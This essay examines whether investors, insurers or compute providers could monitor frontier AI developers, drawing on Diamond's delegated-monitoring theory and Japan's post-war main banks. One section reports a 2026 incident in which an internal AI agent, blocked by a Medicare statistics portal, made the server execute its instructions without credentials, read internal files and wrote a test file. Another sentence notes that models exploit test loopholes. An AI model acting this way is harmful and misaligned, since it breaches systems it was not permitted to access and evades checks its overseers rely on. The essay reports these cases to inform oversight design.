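# Delegated monitors for frontier AI developers and the lessons of Japan's main banks

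## Who could oversee an AI developer on behalf of everyone else

Delegated monitoring is an arrangement in which one party watches a firm on behalf of many others who cannot practically do so themselves. The idea comes from the economics of banking. Thousands of savers fund a company's loans, but none of them can inspect its books, so a bank does it for them. The arrangement might also suit artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies build the most capable AI systems, many people would suffer if those systems did serious harm, and almost none of those people can see how the companies work. An investor, insurer or supplier of computing power that deals with such a company for years might watch it on their behalf.

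Japan had a similar arrangement for its large firms after the Second World War, with banks as the monitors. No published work appears to test the idea for AI against the Japanese record, so any lessons drawn from the banks for AI developers are inferences, even where the facts about each are well documented.

### What outsiders can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains such a system from scratch or significantly extends one, for instance by training it further or giving it new tools. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model does not count. The developer matters most for oversight because it controls the system's basic capabilities, and products built on the system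 inherit the system's faults.

Much of the possible harm falls on people who have no dealings with the developer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems, or systems that escape human control) and systemic effects, such as those on jobs. Someone who loses their savings to a scam that a model helped to write may never have used the model. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the deal that produced it. The developer also suffers when its systems do harm, through lawsuits and the loss of reputation and customers, but it has no reason to weigh a stranger's loss as heavily as its own.

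Outsiders also cannot check what a developer is doing. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers sometimes grant deeper access, usually under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a safeguard would help people break it. Brundage and colleagues expect hidden information to matter more over time, partly because developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use. Tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

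That leaves the developer's own judgement. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management was still voluntary when Bengio and colleagues wrote. The company that decides whether a system is safe enough also loses money if it decides the system isn't. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early.

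### The Medicare portal incident

An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how long a harm can stay out of sight. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that researchers at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, were using an internal model to research public spending on medicine. The model was working as an agent, carrying out a chain of actions on the internet without a person directing each one.

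The agent first tried, and failed, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public healthcare scheme. The portal blocked its requests, but the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, with no account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

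| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | 54 at most |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
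| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

The damage was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the files as aggregated statistics and said that the agent had reached no individual's medical data. The delays are more interesting, and they have different causes. OpenAI seems not to have known about the breach for up to 54 days, until its staff found it in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before the Australian government did. A monitor that depended on OpenAI's knowledge could have shortened only the second delay. A monitor could have shortened the first only by searching the logs itself or pressing OpenAI to search them sooner.

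The government was responsible for some of the remaining delay. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and Services Australia needed several days to confirm the flaw and pass the news upwards. The prime minister's department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, and the government's procedures better suited to malicious attacks than to a novel case like this one. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

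OpenAI acknowledged in Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products. A check that starts when a company releases a model would therefore have missed this breach. One case cannot show how common such breaches are, though PM&C notes that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic later disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia. The department also concluded that developers have the best view of what their models do, but that even they do not know the full extent of the risks. An overseer close to a developer would therefore be close to the best available information, though that information is incomplete.

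### Relationships and arm's length

Monitoring a firm means gathering information about its conduct and acting on it. Aoki and Dinc (1997), in *Relational Financing as an Institution and its Viability under Competition*, divide a financier's monitoring into three stages. The financier can judge a project before funding it, watch the borrower while the project runs, and, if the borrower gets into trouble, find out whether it deserves a rescue. In delegated monitoring, the people with something to lose rely on one party to do this work.

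Aoki and Dinc call financing relational when the parties expect the financier to put in more money in situations that no contract could spell out, and the financier does so in the hope of later profits. All other financing is at arm's length. A venture capitalist who funds a start-up in stages, for example, is a relational financier. The distinction extends fairly naturally to oversight. A relationship-based monitor is a delegated monitor whose information and influence come from long, repeated dealings with the firm it watches, while an arm's-length overseer works from documents, tests and fixed rules.

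In Aoki and Dinc's analysis, a soft relational financier keeps too many bad projects alive, whereas arm's-length financiers close too many good ones. They suggest that the low failure rate of large Japanese firms may have reflected this softness. If the same tendency holds for AI, a relationship-based monitor will err by letting dangerous work continue, which is the worse error when outsiders bear the harm.

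A delegated monitor can punish an AI developer only by withdrawing something of its own that the developer wants. This makes it different from the overseers people usually propose for AI, such as a regulator, which gets its power from law and can punish a company it does no business with. Australia's government plans a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

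An auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard and reports the result. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI developers to have deep access to confidential information and no commercial stake in the outcome. They also want auditors to have to disclose financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between auditing and industry. Delegated monitoring relies on nearly the opposite idea, that a monitor with money in the relationship will pay attention. The main question the Japanese evidence can help answer is whether a financial stake has that effect.

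A model evaluator has the narrower job of measuring what a particular system does. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have found safety problems this way, and developers have fixed them before release. But an evaluator learns little from testing a model about how quickly the company would disclose a break-in. In practice these roles can combine, as when an insurer hires an auditor before it agrees to a policy.

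### Three candidates and a precedent

An investor could withhold further capital. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, and a company that spends on this scale without matching profits has to keep raising money. A compute provider, which owns data centres and supplies computing power to AI developers, could slow or refuse that supply. An insurer could attach safety conditions to its cover or decline the business. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers already exclude AI-related harms altogether, and an insurer that leaves the market stops monitoring developers.

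The precedent is the main bank, which in post-war Japan was a firm's leading lender and usually also a shareholder. Other lenders counted on it to monitor the firm and, if necessary, rescue it. Banks delegated monitoring to one another, so a bank might take the lead at one company and rely on a competitor at another. Regulation supported the system by limiting entry into banking, guaranteeing deposits and restricting firms' ability to raise money on the markets. Aoki and Dinc credit the system with supporting Japan's rapid growth up to the mid-1970s. In the 1990s, however, main banks kept many insolvent firms in business. They had close ties to their clients in both periods, so close ties alone cannot explain good monitoring.

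### Five premises

The case for a single overseer with a close relationship to the developer depends on five claims:

1. One informed party can watch a developer more cheaply than many parties can.
2. The relationship gives that party information that others lack.
3. It has a lever that bites.
4. It bears enough of the loss from any harm to pull the lever.
5. Someone can tell when it does not.

Premise 1 is easy to accept if the alternative is for every hospital, ministry and concerned citizen to investigate OpenAI separately. Brundage and colleagues make a similar argument for shared audits. It is less clear that one monitor would do better than a team of specialists. Aoki and Dinc expect a single relational monitor to emerge where work at one stage of monitoring improves work at another, as when a bank learns things while watching a borrower that improve its next lending decision. They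 expect arm's-length arrangements where separate experts do each stage better and have little to learn from one another. AI oversight may have features of both cases. Watching a training run surely helps in judging an incident that resulted from it, but the work also requires knowledge of security, model behaviour and company governance. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia because a single auditing organisation may not have all of that knowledge.

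Premise 2 held in Japan because the main bank ran its client's payment accounts and could see the money move. A monitor of safety has no obvious equivalent, such as a single channel through which every risky decision has to pass. Brundage and colleagues list investors and insurers, along with users and policymakers, among the outsiders to whom developers are opaque. If they are right, two of the three candidates would have to bargain for information that the argument assumes they already have. Even bargaining might not be enough, because the levels of audit that Brundage and colleagues would trust to rule out serious deception by a developer are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

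A lever works (premise 3) only if the developer cannot easily get the same thing elsewhere and the monitor can use it at the right time. A main bank gained most control over a client when the client ran short of money, which suited a lender because that was the danger it was watching for. But an AI developer could be at its most dangerous just after a successful product launch, when many investors want to fund it.

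The comparison with banking is weakest at premise 4. A bank monitors a firm to make sure its loan is repaid. The firm's other lenders also want repayment, so a bank that protects its own loan will often protect theirs, though a bank with good collateral can recover its money even if the others are not fully repaid. The public wants a monitor of AI developers to protect it from harm, and a developer can pay every bill and make its backers rich while exposing strangers to serious risk. Self-interest therefore gives the monitor a reason to prevent that harm only to the extent that the monitor would also lose from it.

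Suppose, using invented figures, that continuing a training run carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $50 billion of harm to outsiders, and that halting it would take $200 million off the value of an investor's stake. The expected harm is $500 million, so on these figures alone the run should stop. An investor that considers only its own money would not stop it unless it expected to bear more than 40 per cent of the harm. Shareholders in a limited company normally cannot lose more than their stake, which may be worth much less than 40 per cent of $50 billion.

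The Medicare breach is a smaller example of the same problem. A few files of health statistics seem unlikely to have reduced the value of anyone's investment in OpenAI, but bad publicity could have. A monitor that cared only about its exposure, meaning what it would lose if the developer failed or had to stop, would have had some reason to prefer silence.

Someone would also have to notice if the monitor failed to do its job (premise 5). A missed loan payment has a date and an amount, although a bank can disguise one by lending the borrower more. Safety monitoring produces no such signal. Five years without a disaster could mean that the monitor was careful, or that it was negligent and got lucky. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that supervises company accountants in the United States. An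 investor or compute provider that monitored a developer would probably need a similar supervisor, with enough inside knowledge to recognise a warning that the monitor had chosen to ignore.

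## Why hand monitoring to one party, and what that costs

If a supervisor watches the monitor, someone then has to watch the supervisor. Bank depositors face the same difficulty. They cannot see what the bank knows about its borrowers, and if each of them had to investigate the bank, they might as well investigate the borrowers. Diamond (1984), in *Financial Intermediation and Delegated Monitoring*, worked out when depositors can rely on a bank without watching it. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Financial Intermediation and the Economy* (2022), earlier researchers had taken the functions of banks as given. Diamond derived them from what each party can see and what each stands to lose.

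Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, later reduced the argument to a numerical example and a simple test. Handing the monitoring to one party pays when

K + D ≤ min[S, mK]

K is the cost for one party to monitor one borrower, and m is the number of lenders to that borrower, so mK is the total cost if every lender monitors separately. S is the saving from monitoring, or equivalently the loss if nobody monitors. D is the delegation cost per borrower, which is the cost of giving the monitor a reason to do its job, on top of the cost of the monitoring itself. The right-hand side is the smaller of S and mK, so a delegated monitor has to be cheaper than both separate monitoring and no monitoring. With thousands of lenders, mK is usually very large, so the comparison that matters is between D and S.

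### A loan that nobody watches

A firm needs $1 million for a project. It can raise the money only from 10,000 lenders with $100 each, who want an expected return of 5 per cent. The project returns $1.4 million with probability 0.8 and $1 million with probability 0.2, an average of $1.32 million. Everyone agrees that the project is worth funding, but only the firm will see how much it returns, and the firm can keep whatever it doesn't report. A contract that gives the lenders a share of the profits is useless, because the firm will report none.

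The lenders can do better by threatening to close the firm. The best contract is ordinary debt, in which the borrower pays a fixed sum or loses the business. The lenders have to close the firm whenever the borrower pays less, since the borrower would otherwise choose whichever smaller payment they tolerated. Diamond assumes that closure leaves nothing for either side.

If the fixed sum is 1, the borrower can always pay, but the lenders earn no interest. If it is higher, they must close the firm whenever the project returns only 1. They are therefore paid in full with probability 0.8, so the sum has to be 1.05 / 0.8 = 1.3125. The 31.25 per cent interest rate gives the lenders no extra profit, because it compensates them for the one time in five that they destroy a firm worth 1, an expected loss (S) of 0.2.

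A lender who could see the project's result would accept 1 when the project produced only 1, and would never need to close the firm. Monitoring costs 0.0002, or $200, which is trivial for a single lender. But if all 10,000 lenders monitored, they would spend $2 million to protect a $1 million loan.

### One loan, then two

Suppose the lenders deposit their money with a banker, who monitors the firm for them. If the banker makes only one loan, they gain nothing, because they still cannot see the project's result and the banker may lie about it. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Financial Intermediaries and Financial Crises*, Diamond (2022) imagined the banker, the borrower and the borrower's brother-in-law agreeing to report that the project had returned only 1. The depositors therefore have to threaten the bank with closure, just as they would have threatened the firm. To earn their 5 per cent,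 they need a promise of more than 1, which the bank cannot keep when the project returns 1, so the bank fails exactly as often as the firm would have.

A second loan changes this if its result is independent of the first. The bank can then use the interest from one borrower to cover a shortfall from the other, so it needs to fail only when both default, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Depositors who invest a total of 2 want 2.1 back on average. The bank repays them with probability 0.96, so it must promise them 2.1 / 0.96 = 2.1875.

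When one borrower defaults and pays 1, the other must pay the remaining 1.1875. If the bank asked for exactly that much, the banker would keep nothing after a single default, which is the only case in which monitoring earns the banker anything. When both borrowers can pay in full, the threat of closure is enough to make them pay, and when both default, the bank fails anyway. A single default happens with probability 0.32, and monitoring both loans costs 0.0004, so the banker must keep at least 0.0004 / 0.32 = 0.00125 after a single default. This raises the sum each borrower owes to 1.18875.

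| Result | Probability | Bank collects | Bank owes | Banker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both borrowers pay in full | 0.64 | 2.3775 | 2.1875 | 0.19 |
| One pays in full, the other pays 1 | 0.32 | 2.18875 | 2.1875 | 0.00125 |
| Both pay 1 | 0.04 | 2 | 2.1875 | Nothing, as the bank fails |

The borrowers now pay interest of 18.875 per cent instead of 31.25 per cent, and the depositors get their 5 per cent either way.

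The banker expects an income of $122,000 for $400 worth of monitoring, which leaves 0.0608 per loan after the cost of monitoring. This is the control rent, the profit a monitor must be left with for monitoring to be worthwhile. Competition cannot remove it in the example, because a rival who charged less would have no reason to monitor, and depositors would know that. Diamond's 1984 version relied on nonmonetary penalties, such as disgrace. His 1996 version dropped them, so a banker with no wealth has only future profit to lose and needs to expect some in order to have a reason to monitor.

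D is this rent plus the expected loss from the bank's own failure. A failed bank destroys 2 with probability 0.04, so the expected loss is 0.08 for the whole bank and 0.04 per loan. Diamond's 1996 article mistakenly adds the whole bank's loss to the rent on a single loan and gets 0.1408. Using the loss per loan, D is about 0.10. Dividing up the project's average return of 1.32 confirms the smaller figure: lenders get 1.05, the borrower keeps 0.169, the banker receives 0.061 and failure destroys 0.04. The conclusion still holds because both figures are well below the 0.2 that monitoring saves.

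### Who pays the monitor

The borrower in this example willingly pays the whole delegation cost because the alternative is a much more expensive loan. All of the savings from monitoring go to the borrower.

If most of the harm that a monitor prevents would have fallen on strangers, most of S goes to them, while the AI developer still pays for the monitor through more expensive capital, computing power or insurance. In the two-loan example, K + D is 0.101 and S is 0.2, so a developer facing the same figures would need to receive just over half of S before it volunteered for monitoring. Society could therefore gain a great deal from a delegated monitor that no developer would choose to have. This is an inference from the example, but it seems hard to avoid wherever the victims are not the developer's own customers or financiers. Someone would have to either compel the developer to accept the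 monitor or pay the difference.

### Why the monitor has to be able to fail

Depositors in the example do not need to know anything about the bank's borrowers. They check whether they have been repaid in full, and close the bank if they have not, whatever the reason. A banker who neglects the loans or conspires with a borrower is more likely to fall short and lose the control rent. The penalty is crude because it also falls on a diligent banker, whose bank fails only when both loans default by bad luck. But if depositors made exceptions for bad luck, they would have to investigate the cause of each shortfall, which would mean monitoring the bank themselves.

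Someone still has to carry out the penalty, and a depositor with $100 has neither the information nor much reason to sue. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a solution from the economists Calomiris and Kahn, who showed that being able to withdraw money at any time gives depositors a reason to monitor their bank. If enough of them become suspicious and withdraw, the bank fails. Government deposit guarantees remove most of that pressure, as they did in Japan.

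Depositors can trust the bank because it owes them a fixed sum on a fixed date, they can see whether it pays, and it will be closed down if it doesn't. An investor or compute provider owes no such debt to the people who would depend on it to monitor an AI developer, so it cannot visibly default on them. The theory therefore does not support the idea that a financial relationship with a developer makes a company a trustworthy monitor for outsiders. An AI monitor would need some equivalent obligation, such as having to pay a large sum after any incident of a defined kind, whether or not the monitor was at fault.

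### Few clients and shared shocks

Two loans show how diversification works, but a real bank can hold thousands. As the number of independent loans grows, the share that default becomes predictable, the bank almost never fails and the control rent approaches zero. In the limit, each borrower owes only 1.06275, an expected cost of 5.02 per cent, of which 5 goes to the depositors and 0.02 pays for the monitoring.

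Diamond calls this result "too strong", because in practice borrowers tend to default together and a bank can make only so many loans. Cerasi and Daltung (1995), in *The Optimal Size of a Bank*, explain part of why the number of loans is limited. Each extra client is harder for one person to monitor, so a growing bank must hire managers, whom the owner then has to monitor as well. In their model, diversification strengthens the owner's reason to monitor, provided that the bank has borrowed its money, but at some size the burden of monitoring the managers outweighs the gain.

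A monitor of frontier AI would have perhaps only two or three clients, and the same event could hurt all of them. Investors might lose enthusiasm for AI, or a disaster at one company might lead governments to halt the others. A flaw in a widely used training method could cause harm at several companies at once.

The two-loan example gives a sense of how much this matters. The calculation below extends it and is not Diamond's. Let r be the correlation between the two defaults, with 0 meaning that they are independent and 1 that they always happen together. Each borrower still defaults one time in five, but the probability that both do rises to 0.04 + 0.16r. The bank therefore repays its depositors with probability 0.96 − 0.16r, and each borrower has to owe

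F = 2.1 / (0.96 − 0.16r) − 1 + 0.00125 / (1 − r)

The first term is the bank's total debt to depositors. Subtracting the 1 that a defaulting borrower pays leaves the amount the other borrower must pay. The last term is the banker's reward for monitoring, which must grow because single defaults become rarer.

| Correlation r | Probability that the bank fails | Each borrower owes (F) | Cost of delegated monitoring per loan (K + D) |
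|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 1.189 | 0.101 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 1.226 | 0.131 |
| 0.2 | 0.072 | 1.264 | 0.162 |
| 0.3 | 0.088 | 1.304 | 0.194 |
| 0.4 | 0.104 | 1.346 | 0.227 |

Without a monitor, the borrower owes 1.3125. Above a correlation of roughly 0.32, the monitored loan costs more than that, so the borrower does better without a monitor. K + D passes 0.2 at the same point. About half of the rise in cost comes from more frequent bank failures and half from extra control rent. Above a correlation of about 0.53, the arrangement breaks down because the borrower would owe more than even a successful project returns.

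A third client does not help much. If the correlation comes from a single shock that hits every client at once, the threshold for a bank with three loans is about 0.28, slightly lower than with two. A bank with thousands of such loans could tolerate a correlation of about 0.8, because only the common shock could make it fail, whereas a bank with two or three clients can also fail through ordinary bad luck.

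These thresholds depend on the example's figures, including a one-in-five chance of default, and are not estimates for AI. The correlation between failures at different AI developers is unknown and may not be stable. Diamond recalls that mortgage defaults became far more correlated when house prices fell in 2008, and that securities built on large pools of mortgages turned out to be much riskier than their buyers had thought.

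Spreading into other industries would lower the correlation, but it would also weaken the monitor's incentive to watch AI developers. Holmstrom and Tirole (1997), in *Financial Intermediation, Loanable Funds, and the Real Sector*, point out that a monitor's projects may be correlated because monitoring takes specialised expertise in one market. A company that understands AI developers well enough to oversee them is likely to have much of its business in AI. A conglomerate with a thousand other clients would be safer, but it could neglect its two AI clients and survive, so the threat of failure would do little to make it watch them.

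### The monitor's own money

The threshold of 0.32 also assumes that the banker has no money of their own. If the banker put in about 0.1 of the 2 that the bank lends, the bank would owe depositors little enough to repay them even after two defaults, and the correlation would no longer matter. This works because a monitored project in the example never returns less than the sum lent, so the worst case is a modest loss. The harm from a serious AI accident has no such limit, and a monitor's capital could cover only part of it.

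The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that in Diamond's theory, a bank's own capital serves as a buffer against shocks that it cannot avoid or offset with another contract. But too much capital weakens the fear of bankruptcy that makes the bank monitor.

Holmstrom and Tirole consider the extreme case in which all of a monitor's projects succeed or fail together, so diversification cannot help. In their model, monitoring costs c and raises a project's probability of success by Δp, and the monitor gets nothing if the project fails. It will monitor only if it receives at least c / Δp when the project succeeds. Competition then forces the monitor to invest some of its own money to earn that reward. The reward provides the incentive to monitor, while the investment only determines the monitor's rate of return.

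A large stake in an AI developer is not in itself evidence of careful oversight. Suppose that monitoring the developer costs $1 million and lowers the probability of a disaster by one percentage point. A monitor that cares only about money will pay for this if a disaster would leave it at least $100 million worse off than a good outcome would. An investor with a $10 billion stake meets that condition if a disaster would wipe out a tenth of the stake's value, but not if the losses would fall on strangers and the developer would carry on much as before.

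### Sharing clients and choosing risks

Several monitors could also share the same clients. Carletti, Cerasi and Daltung (2004), in *Multiple-bank lending*, study banks that can each lend only a limited amount. By funding part of each loan, a bank can spread the same money over more firms, which gives it a stronger incentive to monitor. The drawbacks are duplicated work and free-riding, since one bank's monitoring benefits every bank that lent to the firm. Sharing is better when the gain from diversification exceeds these losses, for instance when banks are small relative to the projects they fund.

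Their result seriously qualifies the case for a single monitor, but it is less applicable to AI because it assumes that firms succeed or fail independently. If the same shock would hit every developer, three monitors that each took a one-third share of each of three developers would gain little diversification, and each could still hope that the others were doing the work. Shared oversight of AI would then need some other justification, such as the monitors' different kinds of expertise.

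So far the monitor has had no choice of clients. In *Allowing for risk choice in Diamond's "Financial intermediation as delegated monitoring"*, Hellwig (1998) lets the bank choose between funding many small projects and a few large ones. A bank that lends borrowed money keeps the profit if a large bet succeeds, while its depositors bear much of the loss if it fails. The bank will therefore diversify too little unless it can commit to a lending policy in advance. In one version, where monitoring each project has a fixed cost and returns grow in proportion to project size, the bank does not diversify at all, and depositors would do better to lend directly. If the bank can commit, and there are many projects to choose from, the result is close to the best possible.

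An investor that oversaw AI developers might face the same temptation. Backing the one company it expected to win could be more profitable than spreading its money, but would make it dependent on the company it was supposed to restrain. A promise to stay diversified would help only if someone could check that the investor was keeping it.

Diamond has public supervisors check that banks stay diversified, because a bank might not do so if nobody could see whether it had. Since the financial crisis of 2008–09, supervisors have also run stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare if a large shock hit many of its borrowers at once. Supervisors still have much less to do than the bank, because they can check how its loans are spread without investigating every borrower. A supervisor of AI monitors would have no such shortcut, because a monitor's accounts would not show the warnings it had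 ignored.

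## How Japanese main banks monitored their borrowers

Japanese savers had guaranteed deposits and so put little pressure on their banks, which meant that main banks needed another reason to monitor borrowers. The standard account of their monitoring is in Aoki and Patrick's *The Japanese Main Bank System* (1994), which came out of a World Bank research programme. Aoki and Dinc build on Aoki and Patrick's chapter with Paul Sheard in that book. The account describes the system at its height, from the 1950s to the mid-1970s, though some economists dismiss all of it as a myth.

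Many main bank relationships grew out of the government's decision in 1946 to go back on its guarantees of bank loans to munitions companies and on its own debts to those companies. The resulting losses came to almost 20 per cent of that year's national expenditure. Each affected firm split its books into two accounts, one for the old debts and one for only the assets it needed to keep operating. The firm then spent several years working through the old account with a designated bank. Aoki and Dinc cite the economist Takeo Hoshi's finding that the later main bank relationships owed a good deal to this shared work.

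### Before, during and after a loan

Before lending, the main bank judged whether the firm's managers and organisation could absorb foreign technology and improve on it. The technology already worked elsewhere, so a banker could judge this reasonably well without being an engineer. Untried inventions are harder to judge, and Aoki and Dinc note that the venture capitalists who fund them need professional engineering knowledge and concentrate on particular industries. An AI developer's plans look more like an untried invention, so a generalist financier would probably screen them badly.

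While the loan was outstanding, the bank was in continual contact with the firm and could notice problems early. If the firm got into trouble, the bank had to judge whether it was a sound business that had run short of cash or one with no prospect of recovery.

One bank did all three jobs because it expected to pay for a rescue. If it chose a reckless borrower, or let a careful one become careless, it would bear much of the cost later, so it wanted to know how risky a project was before lending and what the managers were doing afterwards. Much of this knowledge was also hard to pass on. A banker who had dealt with a company for ten years could hardly write down everything a stranger would need to judge whether to rescue it.

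### What the bank could see

The main bank's best source of information was the client's payment accounts. A firm might delay publishing bad results, but it could not easily hide from its bank that customers had stopped paying. The bank did not have to ask for this information, because it ran the accounts that the firm needed every day.

Lincoln (1998) writes in *Japan's Economic Mess* that even bankers who could see a borrower's internal accounts did not trust the numbers. They relied instead on personal contacts, which they kept up through years of entertaining, and on retiring colleagues who took jobs with the borrower.

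The bank usually owned some of the client's shares too, although competition law capped its stake at 10 per cent until 1987. The wider pattern of shareholding probably mattered more. Companies and banks held one another's shares for the long term, which protected managers from hostile takeovers. Shareholders elsewhere can discipline bad managers by selling to a buyer who will replace them. In Japan this rarely happened, so the bank's monitoring mattered more.

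Bankers also sat on company boards. Sheard (1994), in *Bank Executives on Japanese Corporate Boards*, studied all the companies in the stock exchange's first section, which lists the larger firms. Most directors had risen through the company, and the outsiders came mainly from its leading lenders and shareholders. A firm was more likely to have a banker on its board if it borrowed heavily from banks, if its largest lender provided a large share of its loans, and if that lender lent much more than the others. Larger, older and more profitable firms were less likely to have one, as were firms with a dominant shareholder or a controlling family.

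Banks may have made these appointments to watch the clients that worried them, or to find comfortable jobs for their senior staff at firms too dependent to refuse. Sheard thinks both motives played a part, and treats the moves as part of the job market for senior managers and as closely related to the banks' oversight. The pattern of appointments does not show how closely the new directors examined the firms' accounts.

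### One bank watching for the others

A large firm borrowed from several banks, and most of them left the monitoring to its main bank. *Reciprocal Delegated Monitoring in the Japanese Main Bank System* (Sheard, 1994) argues that because the banks monitored borrowers for one another, each could spread its loans over many firms without paying to investigate all of them.

The other lenders could not see whether the main bank was monitoring its borrowers. By convention, however, when a borrower failed, its main bank bore a larger share of the losses than its share of the loans, and Sheard argues that this dealt with the problem.

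An example with invented figures shows why that helps. A firm owes ¥10 billion, including ¥2 billion to its main bank. Careful monitoring costs ¥30 million and lowers the chance that the loans become worthless by one percentage point. That is worth ¥100 million to the lenders together but only ¥20 million to the main bank, so the main bank would not monitor. If it has to bear half of any loss, monitoring is worth ¥50 million to it, which is more than the cost, so it monitors.

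This convention is a practical answer to the free-riding that Carletti and colleagues found in shared lending. It also resembles the obligation an AI monitor would need, because the main bank had to pay whether or not the failure was its fault. But the banks could presumably enforce the convention because they dealt with one another all the time. A bank that dodged its share of the losses at one client could expect other banks to do the same to it at the next. The people whom an AI developer might harm have no such dealings with its investors or suppliers, so they would need a law or a contract to enforce a similar obligation.

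### Control without a contract

As Japan's Cabinet Office summarises Aoki and Patrick's account, main banks left a firm's management alone while the firm's finances were good and stepped in once those finances fell below some threshold. Economists call this contingent governance, because who controls the firm depends on how well it is doing.

An ordinary loan contract can also shift control. If the borrower misses a payment, a court can confirm the default and the lender can claim the firm's assets. A main bank usually acted earlier, when the firm was not bankrupt and its shareholders still legally owned it. The bank offered new money in exchange for partial or full control, which might include replacing the managers. Once the firm had recovered, control normally returned to its own managers. Often no shares changed hands, and no contract defined how much trouble the firm had to be in before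 the bank could step in.

Aoki and Dinc summarise Aoki's model of why this might suit Japanese companies. Employees worked in teams and had skills that were useful mainly at their own firm. Nobody could measure each person's contribution, so everyone had some temptation to let colleagues do the work. The threat that the bank would close a badly performing firm discouraged this, because the employees would lose the value of their skills. But the bank can't always tell whether a firm is doing badly through lack of effort or bad luck. In the model, it therefore rescues a firm in moderate trouble and closes one whose results fall below a certain level.

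Morck and Nakamura found in *Banks and Corporate Control in Japan* (1999) that at firms belonging to a bank's corporate group, cash shortages predicted the appointment of a banker to the board, while a poor share price did not. The banks seem to have stepped in when there were signs that a client might not repay them, and to have cared less about whether it used its shareholders' money well.

An unwritten trigger would have some appeal for AI, since nobody can list in advance every sign that a system is becoming dangerous. But a monitor that ignored such a sign would not have broken any agreement.

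### The profits behind the rescues

Rescuing a client was expensive, so a bank would do it only if it expected to earn the money back. Aoki and Dinc describe several sources of profit, or rents, that could make a rescue worthwhile.

Some of a main bank's profits came from its relationship with the client. The bank knew more about the client than its rivals did, so it could lend profitably where they would not risk lending. If the client had few other places to borrow, the bank could also offer easy terms in a bad year and recover the cost in good ones. But the client might then invest less, for fear that the bank would take most of the gains. And if the bank's oversight made the client's employees work better together, the bank could bargain for part of the extra value.

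A bank that abandoned a client in temporary difficulty could also damage its reputation and lose business from other firms that were counting on the same protection.

The government provided the rest by holding down the interest banks paid to savers. Throughout the 1960s a one-year deposit earned about 5.5 per cent, while large listed companies paid an average of more than 14 per cent on their loans. The 14 per cent figure takes into account compensating deposits, which banks used to get around the limits on loan rates. A bank might lend a firm ¥100 million but require it to leave ¥20 million on deposit, so that the firm paid interest on money it could not use. Banks had to cover bad loans out of the gap between the deposit and loan rates, but Aoki and Dinc think the rents were substantial.

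In Diamond's example, the borrower pays the control rent that gives the bank a reason to monitor. Japanese savers paid part of this rent through low interest on their deposits, most of them probably without knowing it. They had few alternatives, because the Ministry of Finance controlled entry into banking and the bond market was tiny. Lincoln writes that the ministry could practically guarantee the banks' profits and that the banks, in return, considered its wishes about who should get credit.

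| Rule | Effect on main banks | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings on deposit rates | Cheap money to lend | Gradual from the 1980s, complete for time deposits in 1993 |
| Official criteria and collateral for corporate bonds | Large firms had to borrow from banks | Began in 1975, complete in 1996 |
| Controls on foreign exchange | Firms could not easily borrow abroad | Major reform in 1980 |
| Separation of banks from securities firms | Little competition between the two, but banks could not sell clients' bonds to the public | Gradual from 1993 |

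The dates come from Hoshi and Kashyap (2000), in *The Japanese Banking Crisis*. Lincoln accepts that the system moved savings to industry rather well in the 1950s and 1960s, but thinks that freer markets might conceivably have done so too, which leaves open whether Japan needed these rules to grow.

### Two kinds of error

Aoki and Dinc say a financier makes a Type I error by stopping a good project and a Type II error by continuing a bad one. Arm's-length lenders tend to make Type I errors, because they generally refuse new money when a firm's prospects look bad and leave the firm to the bankruptcy courts.

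A relationship financier tends towards the second, partly because money already spent changes the calculation. Suppose a project costs ¥100 million and, if it goes slowly, needs another ¥100 million before it returns ¥150 million. Nobody who knew at the start that it would go slowly would fund it. But once the first ¥100 million is spent, lending another ¥100 million brings back ¥150 million, so the bank loses ¥50 million in total instead of ¥100 million. A firm that expects to be rescued has less reason to avoid slow projects. Economists call this a soft budget constraint.

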